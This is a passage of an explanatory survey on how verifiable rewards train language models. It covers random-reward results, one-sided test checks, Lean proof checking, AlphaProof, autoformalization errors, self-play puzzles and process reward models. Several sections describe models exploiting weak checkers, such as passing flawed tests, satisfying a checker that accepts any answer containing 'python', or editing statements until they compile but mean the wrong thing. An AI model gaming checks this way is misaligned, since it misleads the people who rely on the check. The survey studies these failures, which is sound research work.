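The name VeriFree is accurate, because nothing compares two answers during training. But every question still needs a stored reference answer, and the method depends on the exact wording of that answer more than a good checker would. If the reference is 8/5, reasoning that leads the model to write 1.6 earns a lower reward, although 1.6 is equally correct. Human judgement enters in six places, and VeriFree removes only part of one, the rule in the specification for when two answers are equivalent.

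### Training on random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's improvement under RLVR comes from the answer key by replacing the key with progressively worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR collection of questions, and changed only the rule for earning a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

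| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching a most-common answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format only | Putting anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Rewarding incorrect answers isn't label-free, because identifying which common answers are wrong takes an answer key. Training on a single question with a correct label gained 26.0 points.

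The results were very different for other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with rewards based on correct answers, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random, incorrect or format-only rewards. The results also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after all the models' training data was collected, rewards based on correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the Qwen mathematics model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

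Shao and colleagues attributed part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. The model already did this in 65 percent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and made up the output. These solutions were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6 percent. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

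Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because clipping upsets the balance between upward and downward pushes, which should otherwise cancel out on average. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at 1 percent stops receiving upward pushes once it passes 1.2 percent, while the downward pushes continue. A token that starts at 90 percent can never reach its limit, which would be 108 percent. Training therefore tends to favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, and the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

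Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced any. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

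*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination probably does not explain its results, because its training datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Their absence from that list is weak evidence against Wu and colleagues' finding of memorised test questions.

Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text wrapped around each question, makes the untrained Qwen models much worse at MATH-500, so training can raise the score just by adapting the model to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to *Spurious Rewards* and other papers, noting that official releases and standardised evaluations report higher starting scores than those papers do.

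Contamination can't be the only explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more carefully chosen data. They trained both versions on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, 16 times over. When the later version had written the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Since the solutions and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each model had already learned.

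In the most striking result, one run raised the later version's score on solutions written by the earlier version from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain across the 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Identifying the run that reached 80 percent requires an answer key, so a developer with only random rewards would not know which model to keep.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could strengthen a model's existing behaviors, and a contaminated model could already tend to reproduce memorized answers.

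Whichever explanation is right, the full gain over the untrained model shouldn't be credited to the reward. On MATH-500, the correct reward raised this model's score by 29.1 points but beat the random reward by only 7.7, which is a better rough estimate of what the answer key contributed. By the same measure, the majority vote contributed 5.7 points. For OLMo2-7B, only correct answers gave a substantial gain, so the key deserves most of the credit. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as controls. Testing more families is badly needed, since Gupta and Joshi found that of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

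Reports that training tolerates bad labels need the same caution. According to that review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. Llama3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent.

### Checks that can refute but not confirm

Suppose a programming task asks for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and a model's program returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4. The task comes with three tests: 2024 should return yes, 2023 no and 2000 yes. The program passes all three but is still wrong, because it also returns "yes" for 1900, which was not a leap year. (Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.) A program that fails a test is wrong, as long as the test is correct.

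Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability. They measured how often solutions that passed the available checks were wrong. The rate for programs by the small model Qwen3-4B was 21 percent on the CodeContests benchmark and 65 percent on TACO. On logic puzzles, where the checker tested only the format and some basic constraints, it was 73 percent.

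Ordinary RLVR rewards these false passes, and the resulting harm varies widely. Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for clean training. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained on a benchmark with weak tests, the training reward was inflated but accuracy on held-out problems did not change. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce the flaw.

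Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, avoids rewarding any pass. For each failed solution y to problem x, it minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. With β at 1, a failed solution that has become a tenth as likely as it was under the reference model gets only 18 percent of the original push. This prevents the model from running ever further away from old mistakes.

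The method then multiplies the update by the share of solutions that passed. If 4 of 16 leap-year programs pass, it lowers the probability of the 12 failures at a quarter of full strength. If none pass, it does nothing, because nothing suggests that the model has a better solution to move towards. The passing programs therefore affect training only through their number. NOPO also doesn't control where the lost probability goes, and some of it may go to the program that gets 1900 wrong.

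Xu and colleagues mainly report pass@16, the share of problems on which at least one of 16 attempts is right. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B rose from 46.9 percent to 52.9 with NOPO and 48.9 with GRPO. Qwen3-8B rose from 44.9 percent to 52.1 with NOPO and 48.3 with GRPO. NOPO scored highest in nine of the ten model-benchmark pairs. The exception was Qwen3-8B on a set of olympiad problems, where the model caught only 9 percent of its own wrong answers, which left little to train on.

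The comparison changes with the number of attempts, as the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests show.

| Percent of problems solved within | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO makes the model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but slightly reduces the range of problems it can solve at all. NOPO has little effect on first-attempt accuracy but considerably widens that range.

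NOPO's human inputs include the checks themselves, which Xu and colleagues describe as "manually specified". The method also assumes that an answer that fails a check is wrong. This assumption is reasonable for good tests but would be a poor one for the mathematics checkers described earlier, which often reject correct answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones.

A user would also need further checking to benefit from the high pass@16 scores. If one of 16 programs is correct, the user still has to find it, and the public tests can't reliably identify it when a fifth or more of the programs that pass are wrong. Xu and colleagues could count the successes because they had ground-truth labels for the evaluation. A user without such labels may do better with GRPO's single attempt.

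## How much can proof checkers, program runs and game rules settle?

A program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. Some other checks can make the chance of accepting a wrong answer as small as anyone likes, without labelled examples. One of the simplest, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, tests whether the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) is correct.

### Checking a product without computing it

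Suppose a model gives C as the product of A and B:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks a list r of random 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match. With r = (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43), so C passes. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), which proves that C is wrong. (The last entry should be 50.)

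A wrong product fails for at least half of the possible lists. To see why, let D be the difference AB − C, and suppose it has a non-zero entry d in row i and column j. Entry i of D times r is then

$$(Dr)_i = d\,r_j + s$$

where s depends only on the other entries of r. Whatever those are, the two choices for r_j give s and s + d. These differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the other exposes the error. Twenty independent rounds therefore let a wrong product through with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

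The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about 60 million.

The two-worlds argument doesn't apply here, because the definition of matrix multiplication determines each product. The guarantee also doesn't require the model's errors to be independent, because it relies only on the verifier's random choice of r. However, the model must not have access to r before it produces C. If r is (1, 0), the check ignores the second column of C, so a model with access to r could write anything there.

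People still define multiplication and choose which matrices to multiply. In terms of the six places, the test has a specification but no labels or reference answer.

### How Lean checks a proof

Proof checkers apply the same idea to whole arguments. Lean, the one most of the recent AI work uses, is a programming language in which people can write mathematics. Given definitions, a theorem statement and a proof, a small trusted program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

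Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. The theorem's proof is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order:

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

If the function returned the pair unchanged, the kernel would reject it, because the first item would prove P where the theorem requires a proof of Q. In longer proofs too, every part must have exactly the type that the statement and definitions require.

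People usually build these objects with tactics, which are small programs that each advance the proof by a step. A buggy tactic or a language model's poor choice of tactics can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished object. This guarantee assumes that the kernel is sound and that nobody has added an extra axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for missing pieces of a proof. Hubert and colleagues therefore ran a final check on each proof, confirming that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

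### AlphaProof

Hubert and colleagues used Lean to train AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to find proofs. The main training loop works as follows.

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It writes many versions of each, which makes about 80 million formal statements.
2. A scheduler picks a statement and randomly asks for a proof or a disproof.
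3. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and uses the estimates to decide which lines to pursue.
4. If the search finds a complete proof or disproof, its steps become training examples. Failed attempts are thrown away.
5. The improved network guides the next searches.

The translator's single attempt was right 60 percent of the time on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Mistranslations do much less harm than errors in an answer key, which cause wrong solutions to be rewarded. A mistranslated problem is a different problem, and Lean still accepts only valid proofs of it.

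At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Several problems required finding an answer, such as all functions with some property. Another model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, so the team needed no answer key to narrow them down.

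Nobody had to mark AlphaProof's proofs right or wrong, but the system still depended on a lot of human work. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. Those steps also made up a tenth of the data throughout the main training. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start the automatic translator. They also translated the competition problems, because a mistranslation would have produced a proof of the wrong theorem.

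### A result that no answer key contained

By December 2026, machine-checked proofs had reached major open problems. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has checked the main result. The conjecture is that if a reversible map without jumps in either direction connects a space to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, then a smooth map with a smooth inverse also connects them.

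The second requirement is stricter, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates with y = x³. The function is smooth and its inverse is continuous, but the inverse isn't smooth at zero, where it has a vertical tangent. This map fails, but others match the number line to itself smoothly. To refute the conjecture, the model had to construct a space for which every smooth map fails.

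The formal theorem is the negation of the conjecture, which a single counterexample is enough to prove. The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and has no missing steps. OpenAI's six accompanying papers include further results, such as an argument that infinitely many such spheres exist, but GeekRadar notes that the formal theorem does not cover them.

The papers also reach the main result by two arguments. One uses objects called monopoles, and the other uses a theory that Morrison helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that the Lean proof follows the monopole argument. The other argument had no Lean proof yet. The kernel's check establishes the conclusion that the two arguments share, but it can't show that every step of the second argument is sound.

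This is strong evidence that verification can go beyond what people already know. An open problem has no known solution, so nobody could have labelled the model's attempts by comparing them with one.

### When the theorem is not the one people meant

The kernel can determine whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what people intended. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) lists comparing the Lean statement with the standard conjecture as a separate job from running the checker.

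A small slip can make a hard theorem trivial. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One correct way to write this is that for every whole number n,

$$\exists p\;\big(p>n \;\wedge\; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}\big)$$

Someone might write "if p > n, then" in place of "p > n and":

$$\exists p\;\big(p>n \;\rightarrow\; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}\big)$$

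The second version can be proved in one line by setting p = 0. Zero is never greater than n, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would rightly accept this proof, although it establishes nothing about primes.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors in language model output. In one textbook theorem, a certain kind of function has a logarithm exactly when it satisfies two conditions. In the Lean version, the second condition always holds, which makes the theorem false. For example, the function g(z) = z on the plane without zero satisfies the first condition because it is never zero, but it has no logarithm.

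Another example is the textbook claim that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook's unstated assumption is that the matrices have inverses. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns the inverse 0 to any matrix that doesn't have one, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but lacks the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so people don't always agree on what counts as faithful.

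Translating a problem into a false formal statement is usually less dangerous than translating it into one that is too easy. If the statement is false, the prover will fail or find a disproof, and either is a warning. If it is too easy, the prover produces a valid proof that seems to solve the harder original problem.

### How often do automatic translations go wrong?

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) defines a faithful translation as one that represents the objects, assumptions and relationships correctly, whether or not the statement is true or has a proof. Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as a well-formed statement) and two language models each graded its meaning at least 9 out of 10.

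An agent built on GPT-5.2 could search for definitions and see Lean's error messages. Of its translated statements, 87.2 percent compiled, but only 57.7 percent also passed the judges. Human reviewers examined every translation that compiled but was rejected, and found that real errors accounted for 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap.

The compilation rate overstates how much Lean's error messages helped. Averaged over versions of the agent with different tools, the messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements that failed the check on meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can end up with a statement that compiles but doesn't have the intended meaning.

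Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83.3 percent of their translations accepted, with no tools and a single attempt, although here GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Two newer models then reviewed the 54 translations that had compiled but been rejected, and found real errors in only 4. This suggests the true rate is well above 83 percent, but the accepted translations got no second review, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

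As translators improve, the judge's mistakes become the main problem. Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, that share falls to 8 percent, and someone who trusts the judge would spend most of their time repairing faithful translations.

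Lean can help by proving that two statements are equivalent. It did this for nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, which shows without human opinion that GPT-5.2's grading was inconsistent. Hubert and colleagues used the same technique to improve their translator, using AlphaProof to try to prove its output equivalent to a known good translation. But an equivalence proof shows that one statement is faithful only if the other is, so at some point a person has to read a formal statement and decide that it is the right one. The benchmarks for this task rely on such decisions. *MechAlign* (2026) lists one with 200 pairs labelled by people and another with 3,752 annotated examples.

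Reading a theorem statement is far less work than checking its proof. The statement might be a few lines long and the proof thousands, although someone also has to read the definitions elsewhere that the statement depends on.

### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

AlphaProof needed a supply of theorems, whereas AlphaZero, the game-playing system that inspired it, generated its own games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

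AlphaZero played both sides of each game. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program looked ahead to choose a move. When the game ended, the rules determined the result. Training then made the network's suggestions more like the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates closer to the result.

AlphaZero became stronger than the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional program. AlphaZero used no records of human games, unlike its predecessor AlphaGo, which had started from them. People still supplied the rules, the search method and the design of the network.

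The rules of chess have an unusual advantage as a specification because winning under them is what players want. There is no separate intention that the rules could misstate, so an error like the twin prime one can't occur.

### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

AlphaZero inspired Zhao and colleagues' design of Absolute Zero, the method described earlier in which a model solves its own programming puzzles. Python takes the place of the game rules. Whatever a program returns is the correct output, so nobody needs to know it beforehand.

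Running the code also handles some questions with more than one right answer. Suppose the program returns the absolute value of a number, and the puzzle asks for an input that gives 3. The stored input might be 3, but −3 is also right. Absolute Zero accepts both because it runs the program on the solver's answer and checks that the output is 3, instead of comparing the answer with the stored input.

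Puzzles are hardest to check when the solver must write the program. Infinitely many programs turn 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9, so the solver is given a short description and only half of the examples. Its program must also work on the hidden half. A program that passes could still be wrong on other inputs, as in the leap-year example.

The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate for puzzles that are neither trivial nor impossible, so a puzzle that the solver gets right one time in four earns it 0.75. The researchers started the loop with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the base model could have started without it.

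A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, averaged over coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 48.6. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the score rose by 15.2 points, although the model had practised only on code. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained 3.2 points overall, another sign of how much the starting model matters.

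People also decided which programs to allow. The method bans several packages that could damage the computer, and it runs each program twice to exclude those whose output varies. This check is weak, since a program that returns heads or tails at random would pass half the time, and its stored answer would then be arbitrary. More runs would make this rarer, as in Freivalds' test, but the researchers kept to two to save computing time.

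Running a program in Python shows what it does, which is all these puzzles require. It doesn't show whether the program is useful or does what a customer had in mind.

### Hiding a fact and scoring its recovery

Running a program or applying the rules of a game can't show whether a story or summary is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to create a checkable question about such writing anyway in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, where RLSVR stands for "reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards". Their general method is to hide a fact, have the model do the task, and score whether the model can work out the fact from the results.

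The SpyRL method is based on a party game. Five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one, the spy, gets a version with 20 percent of the text masked. The copies then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. The software chose the spy, so it can mark every vote as right or wrong, and correct votes earn a reward of 1.

The reward for writing the summaries is different. It depends on how many votes each writer receives. If the spy gets m_u votes and the other writers get an average of m̄, the rewards are

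$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_u-\bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-\lambda\,(m_j-\bar m)$$

where m_j is the number of votes for ordinary writer j, and β and λ set the strength of the two effects. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and an ordinary writer called Ann gets two. The average for the four ordinary writers is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5, Ann's is −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each.

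This calculation doesn't check whether Ann's summary is bad. She may have written an excellent one that emphasised something the others left out. The votes are a language model's opinions, and a comment in the method's pseudocode calls the writers' rewards "non-verifiable". SpyRL is therefore only partly verifiable, because it checks the voters' training exactly but then uses the voters as model judges.

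The judges' votes seem to be informative. In 100 games for each of two tasks, writers who received more votes tended to produce work that GPT-4o ranked lower. In the mathematics version, where each player writes and solves a problem based on a text, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 rose from 68.2 to 79.5 percent. It reached only 71.6 percent without the spy, so most of the gain depended on the hidden information. It reached 72.3 percent when the voters were frozen, which suggests that exact feedback for the voters matters too.

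People supplied the source documents, the amount of text to hide and the rules for rewarding votes. Wang and colleagues say that each new task requires only a method of hiding text, but the voters also receive criteria that differ between summaries, stories and mathematics. Those criteria are effectively a specification because they state what good work looks like.

### Is a rule just another human judgement?

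Proof checkers, program runs and game rules still depend on human judgement, because people wrote the definitions in Mathlib, the Python language and the rules of chess. For Yang and colleagues, the important change is that people no longer have to evaluate each new attempt.

Stored answers and game rules are both human judgement, but rules are useful because a fixed set of them also covers new cases. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions needed 26,000 stored answers, and each new question will need another. The rules of chess cover about 10⁴⁷ positions, and nobody had to add to them when AlphaZero reached a position that no person had seen.

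A theorem statement lies between the two. It covers every proof of one theorem, including proofs that no person could have found, but each theorem needs its own statement. If people write the statements by hand, the work grows with the number of theorems, much as it does with labels. Automatic translation removes most of that work but again raises the question of whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original.

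A faulty rule can cause more errors than a wrong label, which affects only one item. A badly chosen definition, for example, can affect every theorem that uses it. But people can examine a single definition much more closely than 26,000 answers. On balance, this favours rules wherever someone can state exactly what they want.

SpyRL's rule can determine who had the incomplete text for any number of documents, but it can't determine whether the model's writing has improved. Training on the game can even make the writing worse. A model trained on the mathematics version won only 40.9 percent of story comparisons with the untrained model. To find out whether training on stories had worked, Wang and colleagues relied partly on GPT-4o and partly on ten PhD students, who ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts. The students preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 80 percent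 of the time on one benchmark and 85 percent on the other.

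## How are single reasoning steps graded, and where do the grades come from?

Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but language models mostly reason in ordinary prose, where automatic checks usually cover only the final answer. Suppose a model solves the equation 10 − (x − 3) = 8 as follows:

1. Remove the brackets: 10 − x − 3 = 8.
2. Move the 3 to the other side: 10 − x = 8 − 3 = 5.
3. So x = 5.

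The answer is right, but the first two steps are wrong. Subtracting (x − 3) adds 3, so the left side in step 1 should be 10 − x + 3. Step 2 then subtracts 3 from the right side when it should add 3. The two sign errors cancel, so the solution earns full reward, and training makes both mistakes more likely.

A process reward model (PRM) could catch these errors because it scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model (ORM) only predicts whether the final answer is right. But training a PRM requires steps that someone or something has already graded.

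### Grades from people

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect. After discarding unreliable annotators' work and problems that annotators found ambiguous, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

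They also compared two ways of training the model that writes the solutions. One model started from five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. The other learned to imitate human-written solutions. The first got 23.5 percent of the test problems wrong and the second 22.3 percent. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8 percent of the first model's contained a wrong step, against 11.4 percent of the second's. One flawed solution included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The wrong-step rates are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 percent if both annotators had to mark an error for it to count, and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

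The ORM had learned only from final answers, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85 percent of steps) than with its own training labels (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. Using the ORM's scores as the reward, instead of the answer check, cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 percent without any human step labels. The researchers warn that this may not hold in other fields, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer.

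Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. Their PRM800K dataset has roughly 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They used all but 500 of the MATH test problems for training, and later studies use the remaining 500 as the MATH-500 benchmark.

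Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the project, stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify for the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' standard of a good step as well as the labellers' judgement.

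The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM was right on 72.9 percent, the ORM on 63.8 and a majority vote on 61.3. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions, step labels still gave better results. Lightman and colleagues also favour process supervision on safety grounds, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

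To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the PRM must have misgraded at least one step in each. They estimate that this selection, a form of active learning, makes labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. That estimate comes from the smaller experiment, in which the large PRM, rather than people, graded the steps to save money. The selection also needs reference answers to identify which solutions are wrong.

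"Let's Verify Step by Step" states that "there is no simple way to automate process supervision". Its smaller experiment partly automated the grading, but the grader had been trained on human step labels. Before the end of 2023, another group had found a way to grade steps without human labels.

### Grades from reference answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, grade a step by how often it leads to the right answer. A model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to step i, and finishes the solution N times. If the continuations end in answers a₁ to a_N and the reference answer is a*, the step's score is

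$$y_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a^*]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 6 of 8 continuations reach the reference answer, the step scores 0.75. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random samples. There is also a "hard" version, which the team used to train its PRM: a step gets 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none do.

To test the labels, the researchers marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels based on four continuations matched the hand labels 86 percent of the time. Using the PRM as the reward raised Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent using an ORM. On MATH, the PRM raised the score from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, compared with 31.3 percent using the ORM.

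The phrase "without human annotations" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the steps, since every problem still needs a reference answer. The completer also depends on its training data. Removing the questions behind the 160 test steps from that data made the labels markedly worse.

The larger problem is that a step's score measures whether the completer can reach the right answer from it, not whether the step is correct. In the equation above, a continuation that builds on 10 − x − 3 = 8 and makes no further mistakes ends at −1. But a capable completer may correct the mistake, or it may make the second sign error. If six of eight continuations end at 5 for either reason, the wrong step scores 0.75.

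The hard rule passes a step if any continuation from it reaches the right answer, so sampling more continuations can make the labels worse. If one in ten continuations from a wrong step reaches the right answer, the step passes 34 percent of the time with four continuations and 81 percent of the time with sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they sampled more than four, and they attribute this to wrong steps that pass.

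On hard problems, a sound step can score zero because the completer rarely reaches the right answer from it. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their model solved about once in a thousand attempts. Rewriting the tangent as sine over cosine is a good first step. But if the completer's chance of success from there is still one in a thousand, all eight continuations will fail more than 99 percent of the time, and the step will score zero. A stronger completer would make this less likely, but it would also reach the right answer after more of the wrong steps.

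Researchers have tried to filter out the noise. *Athena* (2025) keeps a label only if a weak completer and a strong one agree on it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) still relies on continuations, but judges most steps by how their score compares with the previous step's. When people reviewed 450 of its labels, they corrected 46, or about 10 percent. The true error rate may be higher, because reviewers who start from a proposed label can easily miss a mistake.

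### Step rewards without the continuations

Continuations take a lot of compute to generate, since eight for each step of a ten-step solution adds up to 80. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by deriving step rewards from a model trained only on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions.

They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, π_ref, stays fixed. Training adjusts the other, π_θ, to make correct solutions more probable than they are under the fixed copy, and incorrect ones less probable. The reward for step t is then

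$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where x is the problem, y_t is the step, y_{<t} is everything before it, and β sets the scale. With β at 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a step that is twice as probable under the trained copy earns about 0.035, and one that is half as probable loses the same amount.

The connection to Math-Shepherd lies in the running total of these rewards. After step t, the total is

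$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

where r(y) is the reward for a complete solution and the average covers every way the fixed copy might continue. Math-Shepherd samples eight continuations and counts the successes. Here, two probabilities give a similar average without any sampling. The value always lies between the plain average of the continuations' rewards and the highest of them, which correspond to Math-Shepherd's two kinds of score. A step's reward is the change from one total to the next, so it reflects whether the step improved the outlook.

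This formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it does not by itself guarantee that the rewards track correctness. That depends on how well the training worked.

Rewarding the change in success rate at each step does have a theoretical advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that using the success rates as step rewards can favour the wrong strategy. Suppose one route has success rates of 0.5 and then 1.0 after its two steps, and another has 0.9 after both. The second has the higher sum (1.8 against 1.5), although only the first always ends in the right answer. Adding up the changes instead gives the final success rate minus the starting one, which is higher for the first route.

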